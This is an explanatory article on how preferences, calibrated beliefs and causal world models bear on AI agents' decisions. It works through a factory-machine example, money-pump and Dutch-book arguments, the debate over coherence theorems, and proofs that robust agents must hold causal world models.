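# Stable Preferences, Calibrated Beliefs and Causal World Models in AI Agents

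## What do preferences, beliefs and a causal model each contribute to an agent?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions over several steps to reach a goal. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, explains an agent's choices by its preferences (what it wants), its beliefs (how likely it considers the relevant facts) and its causal model, which it uses to predict what its actions will change. Many of today's agents run on language models, which are programs that produce text, and researchers have begun to test how far these agents have preferences, beliefs and causal models. In this research, a preference is a pattern in what the system picks and a belief is a probability that it states or acts on, and neither word implies that the system feels anything.

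### From next-word prediction to an agent

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) takes in a huge amount of text and predicts each next word. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To predict well, the network has to match the writers of the text, including where they disagree. If one engineer advises stopping a pump at the first vibration and another advises waiting, a good predictor learns to continue either one's text.

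In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on chosen examples, then reward it for answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, for answers that a computer can check. Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out their working (a "chain of thought") before answering. This has helped most in mathematics, programming and science.

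Preferences, beliefs and a causal model can't act on their own, so engineers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, which is software that supplies observations, memory and tools and carries out the actions the model chooses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the model and harness together. *How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (a set of technical computer tasks), found that choosing the best harness raised scores about as much as choosing the best model. A harness that loses yesterday's inspection from memory could make a model with stable preferences look inconsistent.

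### One machine and several ways to lose money

Take an agent that looks after one machine in a factory. Each morning it can stop the machine for inspection, which costs 100, or let it run. If the machine has a fault and runs, it breaks down, and the breakdown costs 1,000. The standard rule for such choices is to pick the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

Here a is an action, s is a possible state of the world, P(s) is the agent's probability for that state, and u(a, s) is the value of the result, which in this case is the negative of the money lost. With a 20% chance of a fault, running the machine has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−1,000) = −200, while stopping it gives −100 whatever the state. The two are equal when the chance of a fault is 10%, so the agent should stop the machine if the chance is higher.

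The threshold for intervening depends on when each cost applies. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) use almost the same numbers as the factory example for a student who may drop out. Needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. Their threshold is 100 / (100 + 1,000), about 9.1%, because support costs nothing when the student needed it, whereas the factory pays for its inspection whether or not it was needed. Without a stated cost for needless intervention, there is no threshold, and even an accurate probability cannot settle the choice.

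Suppose the factory has records for 1,000 mornings, 50 of which had a fault. A warning light was on for 200 mornings, and 40 of those had a fault. It was off for the other 800, and 10 of those had a fault. So the chance of a fault is 5% overall, 20% when the light is on and 1.25% when it is off.

An agent that ignores the light keeps its belief at 5% every morning. When the light is on, it lets the machine run and expects to lose 50. It loses 200 on average on those mornings, while stopping would have cost 100. The agent loses more because its belief is wrong, even though its preferences are sound.

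Suppose the agent has the correct estimate of 20%, but its ranking of outcomes depends on how the report is worded. The first message describes inspection as preventing a breakdown, and the agent stops the machine. An hour later, before anyone has opened the casing, a second message with the same facts describes inspection as throwing away a day's output, and the agent restarts the machine. The agent has lost 100 by stopping and taken on an expected loss of 200 by restarting. The total of 300 is worse than either leaving the machine stopped or never stopping it. Philosophers and economists have used such losses in general arguments that preferences must be coherent.

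The last agent has sound preferences and knows the records perfectly, but it mistakes the light for the cause of faults. It sees the light on and unplugs it, because the records show that faults are rare when the light is off. It now believes the chance of a fault has dropped from 20% to 1.25%, so it runs the machine and expects to lose 12.50. Unplugging the light actually leaves the chance of a fault at 20% and the expected loss at 200.

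### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions of this kind into three levels. Association concerns what goes with what: how often is there a fault when the light is off? The records settle that one. Intervention concerns what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside, which Pearl marks with the word "do". P(fault | light off) is 1.25%. P(fault | do(light off)), the chance of a fault on a morning when someone has cut the light's power without looking at it first, is 5%, the same as on any other morning, because cutting the power does nothing to the machinery. (If the agent saw the light burning before it pulled the plug, the figure is 20%. What it saw still counts as evidence.)

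A counterfactual describes what would have happened on a particular day if something had been different. Yesterday the light was on, the agent let the machine run, and the machine broke down. To work out what would have happened if the agent had stopped it, we can no longer use the 20%, because the breakdown proves that the fault was there. We keep the fault, change the action, and work out the result. The machine would not have broken down, and the bill would have been 100 instead of 1,000, so letting the machine run cost the factory 900. If we change the light instead of the action, the machine still breaks down.

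Diagrams make the difference easy to see. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes a causal Bayesian network, in which arrows connect variables and each variable's probabilities represent a local mechanism. A causal influence diagram adds decision nodes, where the agent chooses, and utility nodes, which represent its score. In the diagram for the machine, one arrow runs from the fault to the light and another from the light to the agent's decision, since the agent looks at the light. Arrows also run from the fault and the decision to the cost. Unplugging the light replaces the mechanism that sets the light and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The fault stays as likely as it was because no arrow runs to it from the light, but the decision gets worse because it depends on the light.

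A "world model" is closely related to a causal model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. An agent could have an excellent world model for running and stopping the machine and still not know what to expect when an electrician rewires the light. A causal model also covers the rewiring, because it records what depends on what.

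### Coherence, stability, calibration and accuracy

Coherence, stability, calibration and accuracy are easy to confuse. Coherence means that an agent's choices, or its probabilities, are consistent with one another, even if the choices are bad or the probabilities are wrong. Stability means that its preferences or beliefs stay the same when wording, context or time changes but nothing relevant does. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often events happen. For example, if it gives a 20% chance of a fault on many mornings, a fault should occur on about a fifth of them. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are right.

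An agent might put the chance of a machine fault at 60% and the chance of no fault at 40% every morning, however the question is worded. Such an agent is coherent and stable, but it is badly calibrated and stops the machine every day.

An agent can be calibrated without being coherent, though the examples are a little more contrived. Suppose an agent answers "how likely is a fault?" with the overall rate, 5%, but checks the light when asked "how likely is it that the machine is sound?", and then answers 80% or 98.75%. Both sets of answers match what happened over the 1,000 mornings, yet when the light is on the two probabilities add up to 85% instead of 100%. Or suppose half the reports, chosen at random, use the name "lamp L4" for the light, which the agent does not recognise. It gives 20% or 1.25% under the familiar name and 5% under the other. Faults still occur at the stated rates, so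 the agent is calibrated, but on mornings when the light is on, whether it stops or runs the machine depends on which name the report uses.

Calibration and accuracy together do not make a forecaster useful either. An agent that says 5% every morning and an agent that uses the light are both calibrated over the full record. If forced to guess "fault" or "no fault", both would guess "no fault" every day and be right 95% of the time. But the 5% agent never stops the machine, so it pays for 50 breakdowns, which cost 50,000 in total. The agent that uses the light pays for 200 inspections and 10 breakdowns, which cost 30,000 in total.

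*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical diagnosis tasks. It checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another and, separately, whether its diagnoses followed from the probabilities it stated. The second check is needed because a model may state a probability without using it to make its decision. Models that did well on the second check did not necessarily do well on the first, so the two abilities can be separate in real models too. For the strongest models in the study, the mismatch between stated probabilities and decisions was small.

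### Describing a good decision and making one

A current language model will very probably say that unplugging a warning light doesn't repair a machine, something people have written many times. Only its actions can show whether the same model would leave the light plugged in if it were running the factory. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its work by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

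A good explanation is decent evidence that a person is competent. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, orderly ways, so a handful of well-chosen questions can rule them all out. A model may misunderstand it in ways that no examiner thought of. In the paper's tests, seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, correctly defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94.2% of the time, across 32 concepts. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it.

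Those models are old by now, and they were tested on concepts rather than decisions, but the same gap appears in decisions. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 2 models chose among buttons with unknown payoffs. They reasoned correctly about what to do 87% of the time, but even then 64% of their actions went to the best button tried so far instead of exploring the others. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for the payoffs they obtained narrowed the gap. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), Qwen 72B chose between two options after seeing a record that exposed a source as a liar. In the cases where it correctly called the source a liar when asked separately, it still chose correctly only 12% to 20% of the time, depending on the condition, and mostly went along with the lie.

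Frontier models do much better, at least in medicine. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that on 3.1% to 9.1% of cancer-treatment questions, the reasoning named the right next step but the final decision did not reflect it. Some of these cases show hesitation more than contradiction, since models often listed the right treatment among several and asked for more information.

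A model's written reasoning can affect its actions without guaranteeing that the two agree. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, navigated a maze drawn in text. They describe three cases in which the model correctly reported a wall in one direction and walked into it anyway. But when they inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model mostly switched to the action favoured by that reasoning.

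### Why unfamiliar problems matter

The training distribution is the range of cases on which developers trained a model. Within it, a model can rely on remembered text instead of all three properties. A model trained on thousands of maintenance manuals can rank safety above output because the manuals do, give a 5% fault rate because that number appeared in a table, and leave the light plugged in because everyone does. This may be good enough for an ordinary pump, but a test with an ordinary pump cannot distinguish a model that works out the answer from one that recalls it. At worst, the test questions themselves were in the training data, which is called contamination. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, states that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

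Changing the machine solves this problem. Suppose the warning light shares a circuit with the cooling fan, so that unplugging the light stops the fan and causes the fault the light signals. General knowledge about warning lights now gives the wrong answer, and only a model that uses the description it was given will get the right one.

Yamin and colleagues built this sort of check into their training study of six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They taught the models to use a stated probability to choose the action with the lower expected cost, but kept some subjects and some ways of presenting the costs out of the training. After training with written-out calculations, the two larger Qwen models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of familiar presentations. On a whole type of presentation left out of training, such as bets and trades, the same models did worse than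 they had with step-by-step prompting and no training. The models' choices worsened much less on new subjects.

Those researchers knew what they had left out of the training data. Outsiders testing a commercial model seldom know this, because developers disclose little about their training data. The outsiders therefore have to invent problems and hope that nobody has written them down before.

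## Why should preferences and probabilities be coherent at all?

In the factory, one agent stopped the machine, restarted it an hour later, and ended up worse off than if it had done either one alone. Decision theorists have tried to build a general case for coherence from losses like this. They have proved theorems describing coherent preferences, and have argued separately that a trader could take money from anyone whose preferences or probabilities are incoherent.

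### From preferences to numbers

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a known probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists its four axioms, which in plain words are:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
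- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it likes A at least as much as B, it still does when each comes mixed with the same chance of C.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the function's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales.

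Continuity lets us measure how much an agent cares about something. The factory's outcomes, from worst to best, are a breakdown, an inspection and a morning with no loss. We can set the utility of the breakdown at 0 and the utility of the morning with no loss at 1. An agent that cares only about money is indifferent between paying for an inspection and running a 10% risk of a breakdown, so the inspection has a utility of 0.9. A more nervous agent might be indifferent at a risk of 2%, which puts the inspection at 0.98. Both agents satisfy the axioms, and the theorem gives no reason to favour either.

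Crossing a road carries a small risk of death, but people would presumably cross one to pick up a $10 note. That includes the people who reject continuity because they say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but most decisions come without them. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives them from an agent's preferences among acts, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. If these preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine a single probability function, along with a utility function, and the agent maximises the resulting expected utility. Suppose an agent would rather win 50 if a machine has a fault than win 50 if a fair die lands on six. The prize is the same, so the agent must think the probability of a fault is greater than one in six. Enough comparisons of this kind determine the probability the agent assigns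 to a fault.

The method works only if the prize is worth as much to the agent on a morning with a fault as on any other, and if changing the prize does not change which event the agent would rather bet on. Savage assumes both as axioms. His theory also requires the agent to rank acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains.

Neither theorem gives an agent a reason to obey the axioms. That is the job of money pumps and Dutch books.

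### The money pump and the Dutch book

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends all four axioms, describes an ordinary case of circular preferences. A coffee drinker is offered cups A, B and C, which contain one, two and three lumps of sugar. The drinker can't taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, and prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. But the drinker can tell A from C, and likes the sweeter cup. The drinker therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

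Suppose an agent with these preferences holds A and will pay 1 to swap any cup for one it prefers. A trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the agent pays 1 each time. It is now 3 poorer and holds the cup it began with, and the trader can start over. An agent with weaker preferences would pay less per swap but still lose money, under Gustafsson's assumption that anyone who prefers one thing to another will pay at least a tiny amount to get it.

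A Dutch book exploits incoherent probabilities in a similar way. An agent gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain a probability of 60%. It would therefore spend 0.60 on a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and another 0.60 on a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. If it buys both for 1.20, exactly one pays out, so it gets back 1 and loses 0.20 whatever the weather.

If the probabilities add up to less than 100%, the bookmaker buys the tickets instead of selling them. The factory agent that put a fault at 5% and a sound machine at 80% would sell the pair for 0.85 and pay out 1. That agent was calibrated, so calibration does not prevent a Dutch book.

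The argument goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It rests on a theorem about the basic rules of probability, which require that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, logical truths get 1, and the probabilities of incompatible events add up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, if an agent's odds break any of these rules, some set of bets at those odds guarantees it a loss. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to an agent whose odds obey the rules. The converse matters because agents would have little reason to become coherent if coherent agents were equally easy to exploit.

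The Dutch book argument tacitly assumes that an agent that ought to pay 0.60 for each ticket ought to pay 1.20 for both. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls this assumption the Package Principle. An agent could instead notice that the pair always pays 1 and refuse to pay more for it. It would keep its 0.20, but it would still value the same pair at 1.20 when it considers the tickets separately and at 1 when it considers them together.

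An agent can also refuse to bet, or never meet a bookmaker. It might even profit from incoherence. If a bookmaker buys both tickets from it at 0.60 each, the agent is certain to gain 0.20. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". He repairs the argument by assuming that agents accept bets that look better than fair, as well as fair ones. A coherent agent, which values the pair at 1, would then also sell it for 1.20, so incoherence would bring no special advantage.

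Another problem is that the rules require full confidence in every logical truth, including those nobody has yet worked out. An agent that has no idea whether a difficult formula is a logical truth might reasonably give it a probability of 50%. If the formula is in fact a logical truth, that probability exposes the agent to a sure loss. Agents with limited time to think will inevitably break this rule somewhere, and it would be odd to call them irrational for it.

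### Agents that see the pump coming

Anyone can lose to a trader who knows more than they do, so a convincing money pump has to work on an agent that knows every offer in advance. The three swaps above would not work on such an agent. Reasoning backwards, it can see that if it took B, it would then pay to get A, leaving it with A and 3 poorer. It would rather stop at C, so it pays 1 for C, refuses B, and finishes with something it prefers to what it had.

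Gustafsson's "upfront" pump avoids this by changing the order of the offers. The agent again holds A. The trader first offers to go away for a fee of 1. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer B for A, and if it refuses that, C for A. The agent knows it would accept the last offer, because it prefers C to A. It therefore treats the second offer as a choice between B and C, and would take B. The first offer is then a choice between paying 1 to keep A and ending up with B, and the agent prefers A enough to pay. It has paid 1 to keep a cup that it could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

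Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, explain why the upfront pump is more appealing than an earlier pump with foresight. The earlier argument assumed that the agent would still trust its own future rationality after making an irrational move. In the upfront pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading, so the argument doesn't need that assumption.

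An agent with cyclic preferences could try to avoid exploitation by resolving to refuse every offer and keeping that resolution. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) grants that nobody can exploit a resolute agent but denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute. Gustafsson thinks that resoluteness does not defend cyclic preferences. When offered C, the resolute agent still prefers C to A, so it keeps its resolution only by choosing what it likes less. If the resolution changes its preferences instead, they are no longer cyclic, and the money-pump argument was meant to show that they shouldn't be.

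This is a good reply about rationality, but it would not worry an engineer much if the agent keeps its money by following a fixed plan.

### Is there a coherence theorem?

For years, AI safety researchers used these results to predict how advanced AI would behave. They claimed that theorems show that an agent which does not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies to which some alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none. They expected advanced agents to avoid such strategies, and concluded that these agents would maximise expected utility. Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), argued that no such theorem exists.

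He pointed out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems contain nothing about losses or dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorem does concern losses, but it constrains only probabilities. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments come closest to supporting the prediction, but they rest on assumptions that one can reject.

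Part of this dispute is about whether to call the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem a coherence theorem. That would be reasonable, since it shows what a consistent set of preferences amounts to. But someone still has to show that advanced agents will satisfy the theorem's axioms, and Thornley thinks this fails for the completeness axiom.

An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have a "preferential gap", meaning that it cannot rank them. Adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish the two cases. If the agent is indifferent between two pots of $10, it will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. If it has a gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, it may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. Without a test of this kind, a forced choice can't reveal a gap, because the agent has to pick something in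 either case.

The gap need not let a trader exploit the agent. Suppose the agent swaps the egg for the album, then pays a dollar to swap back. Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet it has lost a dollar. But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that such agents never choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the egg may keep the album but will not pay a dollar to swap back. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the policy never makes it act against a preference and protects it from every pump that exploits gaps. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) likewise conclude in *Small amendment arguments* that the small-bonus test need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

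Gustafsson's book, published the year before Thornley's post, already contained a pump designed to force the loss. In terms of the egg and the album, the trader makes up to four offers, moving to the next only if the agent refuses:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1 to end the dealing.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2 to end the dealing.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album less a dollar.

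At the fourth offer, the agent might choose either option. It could end up with the album minus $1, so Gustafsson argues that a cautious agent would take the full album at the third offer. So at the second offer, it is choosing between the album and the egg minus $2. It can't rank those, so it might pay the $2, and it pays $1 at the start to rule that out.

The obvious objection is that the agent could refuse all four offers and keep the egg, without ever choosing something it liked less. Gustafsson replies that by the fourth offer the album is no longer available, and having turned it down earlier gives the agent no reason to refuse now. Accepting would therefore not be irrational, so the agent cannot assume that it will refuse. He concedes that his argument would fail if rationality required agents to stick to a plan whenever they had no preference for departing from it, but he denies that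 rationality requires this.

Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks what advanced agents will actually be like. An agent can follow Thornley's policy even if rationality doesn't require it to, and developers could train one to do so. Thornley's prediction about AI seems right to me, but his policy needs the agent to remember everything it has turned down, and a harness that discards old messages would remove that memory.

 

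The policy does not protect an agent with cyclic preferences either. Thornley writes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms all assume completeness, but Gustafsson does not list completeness among the assumptions of his money pump against cyclic preferences. An agent with gaps in its preferences may be safe from money pumps even though the coffee drinker is not. Many decision theorists require less than completeness. Following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, they ask only that it be possible to fill in the gaps without violating the other requirements of rationality.

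### Why a utility function is easy to find

We may learn very little about an agent from the fact that its choices fit a utility function. Someone could defend the coffee drinker by treating "one lump when the alternative was two" and "one lump when the alternative was three" as different drinks, which removes the cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that, with enough redescription of this kind, any preferences satisfy the theory, which makes it useless as a standard. In the extreme case, we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever an agent did and 0 to everything else, so even a falling rock maximises utility. Gustafsson proposes counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference.

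Random choices fit a utility function too. Economists often model noisy choice by adding a random amount to each option's utility, and in the most common version the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the option's utility and τ sets the amount of noise. If an agent rolls a die to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the formula fits perfectly with τ = 1 and a utility gap of about 0.85. If it tosses a fair coin, equal utilities will do.

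Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that the standard rule by which a language model picks its next token (a word or part of a word) has exactly this form. The scores that the model computes for each token serve as utilities. This is true of every model that uses the rule, even when the noise is so high that its choices are almost uniformly random. They therefore test transitivity and other axioms separately, and find that models choosing between investments are perfectly or almost perfectly transitive.

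A small test of transitivity is also easy to pass by luck. An agent that tosses a coin to choose within each pair of three items can produce eight sets of choices, and only two of these are cycles, so it looks perfectly transitive three times out of four. With ten items and 45 pairs, its chance of producing a consistent ranking drops to about one in ten million.

A stronger test uses the fitted utilities to predict new choices. The nervous factory agent was indifferent between an inspection and a 2% risk of a breakdown. If its utilities are more than a summary of past choices, it should pay for an inspection when the risk is 3% and run the machine when the risk is 1%, even if the report is reworded or lists the options in a different order. The researcher should decide what counts as the same outcome before seeing the results, since any failure can otherwise be explained away by redescribing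 the outcomes. Utilities fitted to an agent that chooses by tossing a coin will predict its next choices no better than chance, and those fitted to an agent that always picks the first option will stop predicting its choices when the options are reordered.

### Agents that never meet a bookmaker

Most agents will never face a money pump, but Gustafsson thinks a single possible pump is enough to show that an agent's preferences are irrational, because rationality can't depend on which situations the agent happens to meet. He does not claim that cyclic preferences usually do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Dutch books: the problem with incoherent probabilities can't be that they will lead to losses, because they may never do so. For an agent that nobody tries to exploit, these arguments reveal a conflict in how it values things, but they don't show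 how much the conflict harms it.

How much incoherence harms an agent depends on its work. Cyclic preferences among cups of coffee don't harm a factory agent that never has to choose a cup. But an agent can lose money even without a trader to exploit it, as the factory agent did when the wording of its reports changed. This is more likely to happen to an agent that works for weeks and can often change course than to one that makes a single decision.

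Humans are capable agents even though their preferences and probabilities are not fully coherent. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices like the ones below, in which the prize depends on which of 100 numbered tickets someone draws.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
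| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. This breaks independence, because the two pairs differ only in the last column, where both lotteries in a pair pay the same. If we set the utility of $0 at 0, preferring L2 to L1 means 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500). Preferring L3 to L4 means the first is smaller, so no utility function can fit both preferences.

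People who choose this way can explain that, when L2 is available, they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain. In the other pair, they may well win nothing whichever option they choose, so they accept a slightly higher risk for the larger prize. Gustafsson gives a money pump against these preferences too, and considers them irrational.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* acknowledges that expected utility theory makes wrong predictions about people in many real situations, but adds that this does not settle how people should choose. The wrong predictions do count against the idea that competence requires all four axioms. Many people with Allais's preferences hold difficult jobs, and few of them ever meet anyone who could exploit those preferences to cause them steady losses.

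## Must a competent agent contain a model of its world?

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent could behave intelligently without an internal model of the world, because the world is its own best model. A robot that needs to know where a wall is can look at the wall instead of building and updating a map.

One of his examples was a self-driving vehicle that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded in the 1980s. It had to follow a paved road in daylight. The first programs built a three-dimensional model of the road from camera images and planned a path along it, but the models were absurdly wrong. Two teams then dropped the model and wrote programs that found the road in the image and steered to stay on it. Both systems drove successfully.

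Brooks also warned against assuming that intelligence requires any particular design. He thought that, for the time being, researchers could only show that some design was sufficient. Richens and colleagues grant that later work largely supported his view, since "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without learning an explicit predictor of what will happen, now handle a wide range of tasks. But such an agent may have learned a model implicitly, and several recent theorems show that a sufficiently competent agent must have learned one.

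In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a proof that, under strong assumptions, the best controller of a system always responds to the same state in the same way. People often take this "good regulator theorem" to mean that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, but that claim is stronger than what they proved. A controller that pressed the same button in every state would also respond to the same state in the same way, yet it contains no model.

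### Coping with a changed environment

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to keep choosing well after its environment changes. Their agent sees some facts, makes a decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The decision cannot alter any fact that matters to the utility. The factory is an example, because stopping the machine changes the bill but not whether the machine had a fault. They leave out problems in which one decision is best in every environment, since an agent could solve those without knowing anything about the environment.

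An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it has seen, and its regret is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy. The factory agent that never stops the machine loses an average of 50 each morning. The best policy, stopping the machine whenever the light is on, loses an average of 30, so the agent's regret is 20. A regret bound is an upper limit on the agent's regret.

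The theorem requires low regret across a large set of changes, which Richens and Everitt call local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. It might keep the light off, swap its on and off states, or add five degrees to a temperature. Hiding something the agent normally sees also counts, as does any mixture, where the intervention is chosen at random. The agent knows what the change is but cannot practise in the changed environment.

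If an agent chooses optimally under all these mixtures, its policy is enough, in almost every environment, to work out the whole causal diagram of the variables that influence its utility, including their probabilities. The exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable makes the utility vary more without changing its average.

The proof relies on finding the mixture at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an outsider knows the factory's costs but not how often faults occur. The outsider hides the light from the agent and tells it that a saboteur will break the machine on a random share r of mornings. The agent should run the machine while the overall chance of a fault is below 10% and stop it when the chance is higher. If the natural fault rate is 5%, the overall chance is r + (1 − r) × 5%, which reaches 10% when r is about 5.3%. The outsider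 raises r from zero, sees the agent switch at about 5.3%, and calculates from this that the natural rate is 5%.

The outsider then repeats this with the light held on and then held off. The agent switches at 5.3% both times, so the light does not cause faults. (In the version of the factory where unplugging the light also stops the cooling fan, a competent agent would stop the machine as soon as it heard that the light was unplugged, even without a saboteur.) If the agent is allowed to see the light again, its switching shares for lit and unlit mornings reveal how often the light comes on with and without a fault. The general proof works through the diagram in a similar way, fixing every variable except one so that the remaining variable can respond only to its direct causes.

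The outsider recovers how variables affect one another from the agent's decisions alone, even for variables the agent never observes. An agent can't make the right decision under every mixture unless its policy reflects those relationships.

Real agents have some regret. When the regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing from the diagram. Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and recovered the causal models from the agents' choices. They also proved the converse of the theorem, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

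They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't make random decisions to see what happens. To keep judging patients' risks well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same would need a similar causal model.

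However, the theorem assumes that the agent can cope with every possible change to every relevant variable. A doctor who copes with a new ward may not be that adaptable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would have some of the causal knowledge, but they did not prove how much.

### Reading probabilities from either-or goals

Richens and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the agent's goals. The environment is a controlled Markov process, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so they don't change over time. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

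A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of n simple goals, where n is its depth. A goal can also include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either carry out a fixed series of repairs or find an engineer and report the broken machine.

The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 54% of the time, and an agent with δ = 0.9 at least 6% of the time. This condition only concerns how often the agent succeeds, so its preferences don't have to satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage.

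Suppose an outsider wants to know how often pressing the restart button gets a stalled machine running. The agent sees the machine restart or fail to restart, and it can always get the machine back into the stalled state for another try. The outsider proceeds as follows:

1. Give the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can press a green button first, and then must try the restart ten times and have it work at most k times. Or it can press a blue button first, and then must try ten times and have the restart work more than k times.
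2. Look at which button the agent presses first. This shows which alternative it is pursuing, so the outsider doesn't need to watch the ten attempts.
3. Start with k = 0 and raise it by one each time, until the agent switches from blue to green.
4. Divide the value of k at the switch by the number of attempts.

If the restart works 30% of the time, the two alternatives have these chances of success:

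| k | Green: at most k restarts work | Blue: more than k restarts work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

The best agent switches to green at k = 3, which gives the correct estimate of 3/10. An agent with δ = 0.1 must also switch there, because the worse alternative at k = 2 or k = 3 has little more than half the chance of the better one. An agent with δ = 0.4 may choose green at k = 2, where green has 62% of blue's chance, and the estimate would then be 0.2.

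More attempts give a finer estimate. With m attempts, the number of successful restarts averages mP and has a standard deviation of √(mP(1 − P)). The failure rate limits how unlikely an alternative the agent can choose, and a standard inequality (Chebyshev's) turns this into a limit on how far the switch can be from the average. That distance is at most √(mP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)), and dividing by m gives the error in the estimate. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the first button adds one, so the depth is n = 2m + 1. The result is

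error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

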